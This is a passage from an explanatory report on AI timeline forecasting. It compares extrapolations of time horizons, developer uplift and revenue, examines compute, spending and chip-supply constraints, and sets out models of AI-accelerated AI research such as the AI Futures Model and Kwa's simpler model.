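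The choice between constant and shrinking doubling times matters most for distant targets. In April 2026, Kokotajlo and colleagues reported that Kokotajlo had lowered his estimate of the 80% horizon an Automated Coder would need from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. One working year is about 2,000 hours, which is 9.4 doublings from 3 hours. At four months each, those doublings would take 38 months and end in mid-2029. If each doubling took 10% less time than the one before, they would take 25 months and end in May 2028. The same 10% would bring forward a one-month horizon at 50% success by only six weeks. The 10% is only an illustration, and no measurement of horizons so far could distinguish it from zero.

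The AI Futures Project now considers this a serious weakness of the method. Its forecasters don't know which horizon corresponds to an Automated Coder, or whether any finite horizon does.

### Extrapolating uplift

Their preferred alternative starts from uplift, the factor by which AI assistance speeds up a person's or a team's work. An uplift of 1 means that AI makes no difference, so the quantity they extrapolate is uplift minus 1, which they assume grows exponentially. The time to an Automated Coder is then

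months = doubling time × log₂((uplift needed − 1) ÷ (present uplift − 1))

In August 2026 Kokotajlo estimated that coders at AI companies were working twice as fast with AI, an uplift of 2. He also estimated that uplift minus 1 was doubling every five months and that an Automated Coder would correspond to an uplift of 20. If those estimates hold, uplift minus 1 has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and the Automated Coder would arrive in May 2028.

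| Input changed | Months from August 2026 | Automated Coder |
|---|---|---|
| None (2x now, 5 months, 20x needed) | 21 | May 2028 |
| Present uplift 1.04x | 44 | April 2030 |
| Present uplift 1.5x | 26 | October 2028 |
| Present uplift 4x | 13 | September 2027 |
| Doubling every 3.5 months | 15 | November 2027 |
| Doubling every 10 months | 42 | Early 2030 |
| 10x needed | 16 | December 2027 |
| 32x needed | 25 | September 2028 |

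Kokotajlo's published date, November 2027, is earlier than the date the simple calculation gives. He bases it partly on the group's full model, in which the doubling time shrinks as an Automated Coder approaches and AI speeds up AI research, and partly on the other two methods.

The required uplift is the hardest input to justify, but it affects the forecast least. The group's full model gives 32 where Kokotajlo uses 20, and the difference shifts the forecast by less than four months. This is the main advantage of using uplift instead of time horizons, where forecasters may disagree about the requirement by a factor of three or more and about the shape of the trend.

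A commenter on the forecast raised the more basic objection that uplift may be poor evidence that AI can work alone. However much AI speeds up programmers, the output is still zero without them if they do one indispensable thing. Amdahl's law partly answers this, because AI can make a whole job 20 times faster only if it cuts the human part to at most 5% of the original time. But the last 5% may be the hardest to automate, and the three-input calculation doesn't account for that. The full model does vary how hard the remaining tasks are, but those difficulties are guesses.

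### What developers gain from AI

The forecast date depends heavily on the present uplift and its doubling time, and the data for both are weak. The most careful evidence comes from two trials by METR (2026). Experienced open-source developers listed tasks they planned to do on their own projects, the researchers randomly allowed or forbade AI on each one, and the developers recorded how long each task took.

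In the first trial, from February to June 2025, tasks took 19% longer with AI, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39% longer. The developers overestimated AI's benefit by about 40 percentage points. The second trial began in August 2025 with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. AI cut task time by 18% for the ten developers who had also taken part in the first trial (confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more) and by 4% for the 47 newcomers (from 15% less to 9% more). These central estimates correspond to an uplift of about 1.2x and 1.04x, and both intervals include no effect.

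The second trial probably understates the gain. Some developers refused to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI, and others were probably put off by the pay, which was $50 an hour instead of $150. Between 30% and 50% of those who took part said they had held back some tasks because they might have to do them without AI. One developer finished none of the tasks assigned without AI. Some also ran an agent on one task while working on another, which makes it hard to record the time spent on each. METR considers the results very weak evidence for how much the speed-up has grown. Kokotajlo treats 1.04x as something like a lower bound.

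People's own estimates are much higher. From February to April 2026, METR surveyed 349 technical workers, whose median answer was that AI made them three times as fast. Their median estimates of how much more valuable their work had become ranged from 1.4x to 2x, depending on the wording of the question. METR thinks value is the better measure because people use AI for tasks they would otherwise have skipped, and a dashboard that takes an hour instead of a week may not be worth a week's work. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed replied. METR's own staff, who know about the earlier overestimates, reported the smallest gains of any group. METR could inspect public work by two of the seven people with the most extreme claims, and was confident that both had exaggerated.

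Even a biased survey could give a good doubling time if the bias stayed constant, and the AI Futures Project relies on this when it estimates a doubling time from Anthropic's employee surveys. Reported uplift rose from 1.25x to 4x in seven months, so uplift minus 1 grew twelvefold, doubling about every two months. The group adjusts the doubling time to 3.5 months because Mythos Preview was ahead of the company's long-run trend, and Kokotajlo raises it to five months, partly in deference to colleagues. But some of the growth could come from changes in the respondents and averaging method, since the 1.25x is a median among 30 heavy users of Anthropic's coding tool and the 4x is a geometric mean from a later survey.

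METR's survey, which asked the same question about three different years, implies much slower growth. The median respondent recalled a gain in value of 1.3x in March 2025, reported 2x in March 2026, and expected 2.5x in March 2027. The part of the gain above 1x therefore doubles in about 7 months at the first year's rate and about 20 months at the second's. With Kokotajlo's other inputs unchanged, his formula gives early 2029 for a doubling time of 7 months and late 2033 for 20 months. The answers suggest that the five-month estimate gives too early a date, but they don't refute it, because they concern the value of all a person's work, and one of the three numbers is recalled and another is a forecast. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) can't settle the question, because it concerns the pace of AI progress as a whole and Anthropic redacted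 most of its strongest evidence.

### Extrapolating revenue

The third method uses revenue, which companies have good reason to count carefully. The AI Futures Project relates the leading developer's annualized revenue to the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a score that the research group Epoch AI computes for each AI model from many benchmarks. So far, revenue has grown tenfold for every 15 points on the index, which has lately risen by about 15 points a year. The forecasters extend this trend to the revenue they would expect of a company that had just built an Automated Coder.

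That threshold is a guess. If revenue grows sixfold a year, the midpoint of the group's expected range of 5x to 7x, a threshold ten times too low makes the forecast 15 months too early. Revenue also depends on prices, profit margins and how much of its compute a company uses to serve customers, so it can rise without any change in what AI can do.

Kokotajlo was struck that horizons, uplift and revenue all led to nearly the same date for an Automated Coder, which made him slightly more confident. The agreement would be stronger evidence if different people had chosen the inputs without knowing what date to expect. The group acknowledges that its members may have unconsciously picked values that confirmed their existing views, and that Lifland had seen the simple uplift model's results before setting his own uplift inputs.

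## Assumptions about computing power, money and data

Time horizons, uplift and revenue all grew while AI companies were multiplying the compute they use. Forecasts that extend those trends therefore usually assume that "scaling continues", which combines several assumptions. One is that companies will find more compute to train models, to run the experiments that lead to better methods, and to run the finished models. Another is that researchers will keep finding algorithms that get the same result with less compute. A third is that models will have enough text or environments (practice tasks in which a model acts and receives a score) to learn from.

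### Effective compute

Forecasters put hardware and software progress on one scale by using effective compute, which is training computation adjusted for better algorithms:

effective compute = A × C

C is the physical computation used in training, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic. A is the factor by which algorithms have improved since some base year. If researchers find a way to train an equally good model with half the computation, A doubles.

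Because A and C multiply, so do their annual growth factors. Training compute for leading language models has grown 5x a year since 2020, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026). Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) estimate in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* that algorithms improve about 3.5x a year. The product of A and C therefore grows 17.5x a year, or about 300x in two years. Growth in hardware and spending alone would give 25x over the same period.

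The 3.5x is much less certain than the 5x. Whitfill and colleagues calculated how much effective compute must have grown to explain the rise in METR's time horizons, removed the growth in physical compute, and attributed the rest to algorithms. The estimate therefore also includes anything else that lengthened horizons, such as better training data. Their 95% confidence interval runs from about 2x to 37x a year. If horizons double every four months, as they have lately, the same formula gives about 20x a year. Earlier modellers assumed much slower algorithmic progress. For his Full Takeoff Model, Tom Davidson started from a measured rate of 1.7x and lowered it to about 1.3x, in case today's improvements didn't carry over to more advanced AI.

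The table gives the time needed for a thousandfold increase in effective compute.

| Yearly improvement in algorithms | Training compute grows 5x a year | Training compute grows 2x a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3x | 3.7 years | 7.2 years |
| 2x | 3.0 years | 5.0 years |
| 3.5x | 2.4 years | 3.6 years |
| 37x | 1.3 years | 1.6 years |

Researchers need compute to test new algorithms, so a shortage of chips could also slow algorithmic progress. The table leaves out this effect because it treats growth in compute and algorithmic progress as independent. It may therefore understate how much chip supply matters to a forecast that assumes fast algorithmic progress.

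### Present growth and spending

| Input | Recent growth per year |
|---|---|
| Compute used to train leading language models | 5x |
| OpenAI's total compute, 2023 to 2025 | about 4x |
| Anthropic's spending on compute | 4x |
| OpenAI's spending on compute | 3x |
| World stock of AI compute, 2025 | about 3x |
| Compute in AI chips sold each quarter | 2.5x |
| World capacity for running AI agents | 4.6x |
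| Chip performance per dollar | 1.49x |

These are all Epoch AI's estimates, from its *Trends in AI*, *AI scaling* and *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). Capacity for running agents has grown faster than raw computing power because it also depends on memory and on the links between chips. The 5x for training is the best-known figure, but Epoch has little data on the leading companies' unpublished training runs since early 2025, so the estimate for that period is closer to an assumption than a measurement.

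Companies have achieved the 5x annual growth in training compute partly by training for longer. Epoch AI's *Longest training run* estimates that training time grows 1.4x a year. It argues that runs of more than about nine months don't make economic sense, a limit that companies would reach around 2027 (90% interval 2025 to 2029). Without longer runs, compute growth would fall to about 3.6x a year unless companies add chips faster. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits* gives a similar figure of 3.2x a year for runs of fixed length (90% interval 2.3x to 4.3x).

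Companies can also keep increasing their largest training runs for a while after growth in total compute slows, by moving compute from experiments to training. Whitfill and colleagues assume in one calculation that training takes a tenth of a company's research compute. On that assumption, a company that bought no new chips could increase its largest training run 5x a year for about 17 months, but by then it would have no compute left for experiments.

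In April 2026, Axios' *AI's compute wars* put that year's capital spending by the biggest cloud companies at nearly $700 billion and reported that even this wasn't buying enough compute to meet demand. In May, Epoch AI expected total AI capital spending to approach an annual rate of $1 trillion during 2026, almost 1% of world output. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter, compared with $433 million in all of 2023.

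The supply of AI chips has so far kept up with at least one aggressive forecast. Dean assumed for *AI 2027* that the world's stock of AI compute would grow 2.25x a year, from the equivalent of 10 million Nvidia H100 chips in early 2025 to 100 million by the end of 2027. By the end of 2025, manufacturers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents, which is roughly what that growth rate implies.

### Power, chips and money

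Epoch AI's 2024 study *Can AI scaling continue through 2030?* looked for the point at which training compute could no longer physically grow 4x a year. It considered electric power, chip manufacturing, data, and a "latency wall" caused by unavoidable delays in the training computation. It concluded that a training run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP, about 10,000 times the size of GPT-4's, would probably be feasible by 2030. The Decoder reported that power and chip production were the biggest obstacles. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* later found that investment, data and energy could also stay on trend until 2030. According to that report, the most likely causes of a break in the trend were a change in investor sentiment, tight regulation, shortages of chips or energy, and AI automating much of the research.

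Electricity supply now looks less likely to limit the growth of AI computing power than it did. Epoch AI and EPRI, an electricity research institute, expected the largest training runs of 2030 to draw 4 to 16 gigawatts. The largest data centres are now approaching one gigawatt, and Epoch AI's *AI energy use* finds that the power capacity of the largest has doubled every ten months since mid-2024. At that pace it would pass 4 gigawatts in 2028 and reach 16 around the start of 2030. A gigawatt site takes about two years to build, so companies must already be committing to the sites they want for 2028. A claim spread widely this spring that half of the American data centre capacity planned for 2026 would be late or cancelled, but the consultancy SemiAnalysis disputed it in *Stop Saying Half of 2026 US Datacenter*.

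Chips take longer. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times*, from September 2025, compares how long companies wait for compute at different scales:

| Investment by one company | What it has to do | Wait |
|---|---|---|
| Under $30 million | Rent chips | Almost none |
| $30 million to $1 billion | Buy chips | About 6 months |
| $3 billion | Build a data centre | 1–2 years |
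| $10–30 billion | Build a very large data centre or power plant | 2–3 years |
| $30 billion | Upgrade a chip factory | 2 years |
| $300 billion | Build a new leading-edge chip factory | 4–5 years |

One article argues that investors want to see what one round of spending earns before they fund a round ten times larger, and that the wait grows by about a year with each tenfold step. A company would then get a trillion-dollar stock of compute around 2035, rather than in 2030 as the trend at the time suggested. The size of the effect is doubtful. The article elsewhere gives a figure of eight months per step, and says it might be only four. xAI also built its first Colossus data centre in 122 days, when such projects usually take one to two years.

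Investors have also proved less cautious than the argument supposes. In November 2025, when Anthropic's annualized revenue was below $9 billion, it announced a $50 billion building programme. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) traces nearly $50 billion of debt raised for the programme, much of it in early 2026, before the company's revenue jumped. Lenders provided $34.5 billion for chips and about $15.2 billion for five data centres. Broadcom, which supplies the chips, promised to cover most of the losses on $30 billion of the chip debt if Anthropic stopped paying, and Google gave similar support for the data centres. Lenders took the remaining $4.5 billion of chip debt without Broadcom's protection, at 8.5% interest rather than the 5.75% on the protected debt. Epoch concludes that finance is unlikely to be the immediate limit. That seems right, though it depends on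 large suppliers continuing to back the debt of a much younger company.

The harder limit is that OpenAI and Anthropic cannot outgrow the industry indefinitely. They have done so by taking a larger share of the world's compute, and together held about 15–20% at the end of 2025. If they start at 20% and quadruple their compute every year while the world's triples, they will hold about 80% within five years. After that, they can grow only as fast as the industry does. If chip performance per dollar improves 1.49x a year, continuing to quadruple compute would then require spending to grow about 2.7x a year. At that rate, spending of $1 trillion in 2027 would reach $19 trillion in 2030, nearly a fifth of the world's present annual output.

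Epoch's publications differ on whether current trends can continue. Its November dashboard says that they "appear set to continue through 2030", while its May essay calls the growth in compute unsustainable unless the world economy changes fundamentally soon. The earlier studies were mainly about what was technically feasible, and the essay was about who would pay. The essay doesn't predict a sudden stop, because even with flat spending, companies would keep adding better chips to the ones they already own.

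### What a slowdown does to the dates

Whitfill and colleagues estimate how much a slowdown in compute would delay longer time horizons, assuming that the horizon depends on effective compute alone. They compared larger and smaller models within two families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, whose members share the same algorithms. When they plotted horizon against effective compute on logarithmic axes, the points lay close to a straight line with a slope of about 0.45, so ten times the effective compute gives a horizon about 2.8 times as long.

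Second, they assume that algorithmic progress depends on compute for experiments, and that new ideas get harder to find. In such a model, the growth rate of A settles at a fixed multiple of the growth rate of experimental compute. An estimate for OpenAI that they quote puts the multiple at about 0.95. Both parts of effective compute then grow in step with the company's compute, and the result is a simple rule:

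future horizon growth = past horizon growth × (future compute growth ÷ past compute growth)

Growth rates here are measured on a logarithmic scale, so a fall from 4x to 2x a year halves the rate. Using the figures above, if compute grows 4x a year, the horizon doubles every 6.8 months, close to METR's long-run figure of seven months. If compute grows 2x a year, the horizon doubles every 13.6 months.

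OpenAI's projections, reported in September 2025, had its compute growing at roughly the past rate until about 2028 and more slowly after that. Whitfill and colleagues applied the rule to this path. Compared with the simple trend, this delayed a one-month horizon at 50% success from 2029 to 2033, and one at 80% success by seven years. Harder targets are delayed more because more of the progress toward them comes after the slowdown. The data also show some signs of diminishing returns to compute, and a version that allows for this delays even a one-week horizon by seven years instead of two.

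The rule assumes that horizons have grown at a constant rate, but since 2024 they have doubled much faster without a comparable acceleration in training compute growth. The faster doubling might be a one-off gain from reinforcement learning, or the link between compute and horizons might have changed. Kwa and colleagues expected a compute shortage to have a milder effect than the rule implies, because companies would respond by investing more in algorithms.

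Faster doubling also means that some targets are now reached before the slowdown. The next table starts from the April 2026 horizons used earlier, 16 hours at 50% success and 3 hours at 80%. It assumes that horizons double every four months until January 2028 and applies the rule from then on.

| Target | No slowdown | Compute growth halves | Compute growth falls to a quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| One working month, 50% success | May 2027 | May 2027 | May 2027 |
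| One working month, 80% success | March 2028 | May 2028 | September 2028 |
| One working year, 80% success | May 2029 | October 2030 | July 2033 |

The assumption about compute after 2028 makes little difference to a forecast with a near target, but it may matter more than any other assumption for forecasters who think expert-level work requires year-long reliability.

The AI Futures Project also builds a slowdown into its models. In December 2025 it assumed slower growth in the leading company's compute and workforce than it had for *AI 2027*, which moved its modelled date for a superhuman coder about a year later. Counting experimental compute as an input added roughly another year. The group saw a significant chance that growth in such inputs would soon slow as companies reached limits on chip production, investment, energy and hiring. For the same slowdown in compute, its models should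 give a smaller delay than the simple rule above, because in them AI labour can speed up research even when compute is scarce. Whitfill and colleagues' forecast is explicitly conditional on AI labour not having this effect.

### Forecasts from a required amount of compute

Before anyone had timed AI on long tasks, forecasters worked from a threshold. They estimated how much effective compute human-level AI would need, and then calculated when somebody could afford it:

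years to target = log(required compute ÷ present compute) ÷ log(yearly growth factor)

Forecasters based the first computing thresholds on the human brain. In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec used the brain's estimated operations per second to predict AGI in 2010, and in 1999 he moved the date to 2040. Ajeya Cotra's 2020 biological anchors report instead estimated how much compute it would take to train something like a brain. Allowing for better algorithms, she estimated a median date of 2050 for transformative AI.

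Matthew Barnett's 2023 framework dropped most of the biology. His central estimate of the requirement was 10³² FLOP with 2023 algorithms, with a standard deviation of three orders of magnitude. That is 5 million times the roughly 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP used for GPT-4. If effective compute grew 17.5x a year, it would close that gap in 5.4 years, and a thousandfold error in the requirement would change that by only 2.4 years. The method is appealing because even a very poor estimate of the requirement has a limited effect on the forecast while growth is fast. Once growth slows, the same error can shift the forecast by decades.

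Barnett's own dates were later, partly because he expected spending to reach a limit and partly because he added about four years for robotics. He thought transformative AI would probably arrive within about 15 years if there were no substantial delays or large disasters such as war. After allowing for regulation, other delays and flaws in his model, he gave a median of 20 to 30 years.

It is too early to judge these forecasts, because AI hasn't reached the target. The AI Futures Project thinks the method has a surprisingly good record, citing Ray Kurzweil and Shane Legg, who said around 2000 that AGI would come in the late 2020s. But Moravec's first date has already proved wrong, and Kurzweil's and Legg's are still open. The growth rates are easier to judge, and modellers set them too low. Davidson's model originally gave 2040, but with newer figures for compute and algorithms it gives the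 late 2020s or early 2030s. In the economic model in *GATE* (2025), investment buys effective compute, which automates work and so pays for more investment. With its median settings, the model gives 2034. It also implies that the world should immediately invest $25 trillion in AI, a result that Epoch AI, which built the model, calls dubious.

Nobody has been able to test the compute thresholds, and modellers adjust them by hand. Epoch AI's *Direct Approach Interactive Model* derives a requirement from the compute needed to train a model to imitate human reasoning. This figure is treated as an upper bound because another method might need less compute, so the model shifts it towards 10²⁵ FLOP by a fixed proportion, for example from 10³² to 10³⁰. Sarma and colleagues want independent reviewers to challenge the core assumptions of such models, as they would with climate or economic models. The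 AI Futures Project has kept the threshold but changed how it is derived. In its original model, Lifland and colleagues explain, a guess about the time horizon of an Automated Coder determines the effective compute required.

### Whether more scale will be enough

Every calculation so far assumes that enough effective compute eventually produces expert-level AI. *Slowdown After 2028* gives strong reasons to doubt this, though it doesn't claim that scaling has already failed. It argues that funding can't sustain the present growth in training compute beyond about 2029, after which compute would grow three to four times more slowly. Progress like that of the six years after ChatGPT's release would then take 20 to 25 years. Developers would also have no fresh supply of human-written text, because this decade's models will have used it up. The obvious substitute is reinforcement learning on tasks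 that a computer can score, but that may only draw out abilities a model has already learned from text.

A scaling law is a regular relation between training compute and how well a model predicts text. *Since the end of (very weak) training scaling laws* argues that such a law could still hold but stop being useful, because nobody would have enough text to keep scaling up training. There may already be too little text for training with 2026 compute, and the shortage will probably be severe by 2028 to 2030.

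Current models also fall short in ways that benchmark scores don't show. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that in November 2026, Epoch tested six models on real tasks from its staff's work. None met its standard for an employee, including the two with the highest scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index.

The best reply is that reinforcement learning has worked well so far. Since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, the leading score on Epoch's index has risen by 14 points a year, compared with 6 for models without that training. The method may only draw out abilities that models already have, but that wouldn't matter to an employer as long as there were more to draw out. Compute is also likely to grow substantially. Even the post that raises the concern about text forecasts that models in 2031 will have 200 to 400 times the compute of today's models, or about a third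 of that if an investment bubble bursts.

In December 2025, Kokotajlo replied more broadly that critics had named one supposed limit of current methods after another, and that AI kept overcoming them. He took two of these limits seriously, that models learn little on the job and that they need far more examples than people do. But he wasn't sure AI would have to overcome either before it could automate most AI research, because companies might manage with a much wider range of practice tasks and regular retraining on what their deployed agents had learned.

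That depends on whether companies can make good practice tasks for work that ordinary software can't score, such as advising a client. They would need either people to judge the results, which is slow and expensive, or AI judges that are good at the work.

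## Models in which AI speeds up AI research

Forecasts based on compute alone leave out the work that AI does to improve AI. If that work matters, better AI speeds up research, which produces better AI sooner. Several groups have built mathematical models of this loop to estimate AI-attributable acceleration, which is how many times faster AI progresses than it would without AI's help.

The Automated Coder dates given earlier are based on the AI Futures Model, which has 33 parameters. The AI Futures Project based some of them on data and describes the rest as intuitive guesses.

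### From code to better software

The model starts from a leading AI company's compute, human staff and current AI capability. The forecasters assume the future paths of compute and staff in advance. The company divides its compute in fixed shares among training, experiments and running AI coders. The model represents capability as effective compute, E = A × C, where C is training compute and A is software efficiency.

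The share of coding tasks that AI can do grows with E along an S-shaped curve whose ceiling is 105% by default. With a ceiling of exactly 100%, a few tasks would always be left for people, and the Automated Coder (AC) might never arrive. The forecasters extrapolate time horizons, uplift or revenue to estimate how much effective compute an AC needs.

The model then adds up the labour on all the coding tasks:

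coding labour = (average of Gᵢ^ρ)^(1/ρ)

Gᵢ is the combined human and AI labour on task i. The number ρ sets how far extra labour on one task can make up for a shortage on another. At its default value of −2, the extra labour doesn't help much. Suppose coding consists of two equally important tasks, and people divide their time evenly between them. AI then takes over the first task, supplying 100 times as much labour as people did, and all the people move to the second, doubling the labour there. Average labour per task is now 51 times as high, but the formula gives only 2.8 times as much useful coding labour. The model also raises useful coding labour to a power of about 0.5, because many coders working in parallel get in each other's way. Four times as much coding labour therefore helps only as much as making every coder twice as fast.

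Coding labour and chips together determine how quickly the company gets experiments done:

X = (αK^ρₓ + (1 − α)L^ρₓ)^(1/ρₓ)

X is the rate of experiments, L is coding labour after the adjustment for crowding, and K is experiment compute, which has its own diminishing returns. The weight α lies between 0 and 1. The median estimate of ρₓ is about −0.15, so labour and compute can partly replace each other, but no amount of labour removes the need for compute. The original version of the model gave a 90% interval of 2 to 201 for the factor by which unlimited coding labour would speed up research.

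Fast experiments are of little use if researchers choose the wrong ones. Research taste, T, is the value a researcher gets from each experiment. The model sets the median human researcher's taste at 1 and originally set a 99.9th-percentile researcher's at 3.7. AI's taste improves by a fixed number of human standard deviations each time E grows by a given factor. AI replaces the researchers whose taste is worse than its own, and the company's taste is the average across the AI and the remaining researchers. This average rises slowly while AI displaces only the weakest researchers, and much faster once AI has better taste than most researchers.

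This is the most speculative part of the model. Even within the human range, the evidence for the assumed pattern includes a survey with only 12 respondents. If the pattern is extended to nine standard deviations above the median, an AI at that level would learn about 45 times as much from each experiment as a typical researcher, and no human data can show whether that is possible.

The last two equations turn research into better software:

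R = T × X

dA/dt = R × A^(1 − β)

R is research effort, A is software efficiency, and dA/dt is the rate at which A grows. β measures how much harder new ideas become to find as software improves. If β is above zero and research effort stays constant, the percentage growth in A keeps slowing. A higher A raises E, and the calculation repeats. In August 2026, the group added a delay for training a new model before a software improvement takes effect, which made the fastest accelerations less likely.

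An AC with top-level research taste is a Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR). Later milestones include TED-AI and artificial superintelligence. The group defines a superintelligence as an AI that exceeds the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks by twice the gap between the best humans and the median professional. To estimate when these two milestones will be reached, the model converts skill at AI research into general ability, a conversion the group says it calculates "very roughly".

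### The return parameter

Once AI does all the research, better software has two opposing effects. It increases research effort, but it also uses up the easier ideas. Suppose each doubling of A multiplies research effort by 2^m. According to the last equation, the next doubling of A will need 2^β times as much effort. The return parameter compares the two:

r = m ÷ β

If r is above 1, effort grows faster than difficulty, so each doubling takes less time than the one before, even without new chips. If r is below 1, each doubling takes longer. If r is exactly 1, the doubling time stays constant.

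Suppose that doubling software efficiency lets the same chips run twice as many equally good AI researchers, and that two researchers do twice as much as one. Then m is 1. The first doubling takes 12 months in each case below.

| Case | r | 1st doubling | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 5th |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ideas get harder slowly (β = 0.67) | 1.5 | 12 months | 9.5 | 7.6 | 6.0 | 4.8 |
| Ideas get harder quickly (β = 1.33) | 0.75 | 12 months | 15.1 | 19.0 | 24.0 | 30.2 |
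| Ideas get harder slowly, but experiments need scarce chips (β = 0.67, m = 0.5) | 0.75 | 12 months | 13.5 | 15.1 | 17.0 | 19.0 |

In the first case, the second doubling needs 1.59 times as much effort as the first, but the company has twice as many AI researchers, so it takes 9.5 months. In the second case, the second doubling needs 2.52 times as much effort as the first and takes 15.1 months.

The third case makes the same assumption about ideas as the first but adds a bottleneck. Research effort depends equally on labour and experiment compute, and the compute is fixed. Doubling the number of AI researchers raises effort only 1.41 times, less than the 1.59 needed to keep the doubling time constant, so the acceleration disappears. The company could keep the doubling time at 12 months by increasing its experiment compute by 26% during each doubling. AI companies' compute has recently grown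 much faster than that. The feedback loop may therefore still contribute to rapid progress while companies keep buying chips, although it can't sustain itself on fixed hardware.

*How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (Davidson and Houlden, 2025) uses a range of 0.4 to 3.6 for r, with a median of 1.2. If r is log-uniformly distributed over that range, the probability that r exceeds 1 is just under 60%.

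The AI Futures Model has no single r, but it has a similar threshold for research taste. If taste doubles more than β times for each doubling of effective compute, improvements in taste alone are enough to make progress accelerate. With Lifland's inputs from December 2025, taste passed this threshold in 38% of simulations. In the median case, if only taste improved, each doubling of AI's speed-up of research would take 20% longer than the last.

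### Why one model gives three dates

Lifland and colleagues each used the model to forecast the Automated Coder in August 2026, assuming that development goes as fast as is technically feasible:

| Forecaster | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 90% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

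Kokotajlo and Lifland use the same equations, but their medians are 26 months apart because they chose different ranges of values for the inputs. Each forecaster runs many simulations with values drawn from those ranges. A moderate disagreement about one important input can produce a gap like this. In the simple uplift calculation described earlier, changing the doubling time from five months to ten moves the AC's arrival from May 2028 to early 2030.

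The forecasters also disagree about how far to trust the result. Kokotajlo adjusted it by one month because he judged that events were moving at about 75% of the pace in *AI 2027*, which would mean an AC in mid-2027. Lifland drew on his experience with the group's earlier model, which gave a median of December 2028 for a superhuman coder. He had chosen 2030 because he suspected unknown errors, and he now thinks 2030 was the better forecast.

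Such doubts change the median as well as the tail. Halstead's simulations gave a 70% chance of an AC by January 2030 and nearly 90% by January 2035, each about ten percentage points higher than in his published forecast. On his final curve, the probability takes a year to rise from 50% to 60%, so moving another ten percentage points from the early years to the distant future would delay his median by about a year, even if he had learned nothing new about AI's current progress.

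Estimates of research taste matter more for what happens after the AC. In August, Lifland, Halstead and Kokotajlo set the rate at which AI's research taste improves at 2.3, 2.69 and 3 respectively, on the model's scale. Lifland had raised his estimate from 2.1 after seeing a forthcoming evaluation by P-Zero Research. In preliminary results from P-Zero, Claude Opus 5 matched human experts on research-taste tasks with checkable answers.

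With Lifland's original inputs, the median simulation took five years to get from an AC to superintelligence. Lifland's own estimate was about two years and Kokotajlo's about a year and a half, partly because the model leaves out AI's help with designing and making chips. Adding their own estimates to their August medians for the AC puts superintelligence in early 2032 for Lifland and mid-2029 for Kokotajlo, with SAR and TED-AI arriving between the AC and superintelligence. These dates are rough because medians don't add exactly and both men revised their views of this period in August. To allow for the missing chip research, Halstead capped the time from AC to TED-AI at two, five or ten years in three-quarters of his simulations. In November, the group moved its forecasts much earlier.

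### The critique of the *AI 2027* model

The AI Futures Model replaced the timelines model that the group had published with *AI 2027*. In one version of the earlier model, each doubling of the time horizon takes 10% less time than the last, so the horizon becomes infinite at a finite date. In a long critique in June 2025, the pseudonymous blogger titotal argued, among other objections, that there was little evidence for such a curve.

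The forecast also depends mostly on the assumed shape of the curve, and oddly little on what AI can do today. If the first doubling takes five months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before, any number of doublings would take less than 50 months in total (5 ÷ 0.1). An AI with a 15-minute horizon would reach 2,000 hours in about 37 months, and one with a 15-second horizon in about 43. A sixtyfold difference in present ability therefore changes the date by only six months, whereas with a constant doubling time it would change it by two and a half years. titotal also pointed out that a graph published to illustrate the forecast did not resemble a typical run of the model.

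The AI Futures Project still prefers a curve that rises to infinity. It argues that AI will eventually outperform people at tasks of every length, so the horizon must at some point become infinite. That is a reasonable argument about where the curve ends, but it doesn't support the 10% figure or a steep rise in the next few years. Users of the new model can choose a constant doubling time instead.

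The group has, however, acknowledged two faults in how the old model treated AI's contribution to research. The group had unknowingly assumed that ideas don't get harder to find, so that permanently doubling the speed of research would permanently double the growth rate of software efficiency. A bug also made AI's speed-up of research grow too quickly on the way to a superhuman coder. Changes to this part of the model moved its date for a superhuman coder about two years later, and new estimates of other inputs, mostly about time horizons, added about another year. Together with the changes to compute and staffing, these revisions moved the date, with median inputs, from January 2027 to December 2031.

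The rebuilt model also gives slower acceleration afterwards. In the old model, each doubling of AI's speed-up took about 0.7 times as long as the one before. Only 17% of the new model's simulations accelerated at least that fast when only taste improved.

The rebuilt model's forecasts still depend on the curve's shape. In Kokotajlo's December 2025 version, assuming that horizons grow at a constant rate delayed the AC by five years, to 2034. Thomas Kwa reports in METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) that changing this parameter alone could move the AC from 2028 to 2049.

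### A simpler model and a broader one

Kwa reduced the 33 parameters to 8. His model leaves out time horizons, and it treats coding and research taste as one kind of work. In the notation used above, its main equation is

dA/dt = (H ÷ (1 − f))^a × C^z × A^(1 − β)

H is human labour, C is compute, and f is the share of research tasks that AI has automated. This share rises with effective compute but never reaches 100%. People work only on the remaining tasks, so when f is 50%, each of those tasks gets twice as much human labour. The exponents a and z set how much labour and compute contribute. Kwa assumes that f was between 25% and 50% in January 2026 and that software efficiency was then growing fivefold a year. His median date for 99% automation is in 2032.

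Because Kwa chose cautious assumptions, his result suggests that a date in the early 2030s doesn't depend on the steep curves that titotal criticised. It does depend heavily on compute. With values from the middle of Kwa's ranges, a is about 0.2, so automating 99% of tasks speeds up research only about 2.6 times, even though it puts 100 times as many people on each remaining task. Compute contributes more to the growth in research output, and Kwa assumes that compute grows 2.6x a year until 2029 and more slowly after that.

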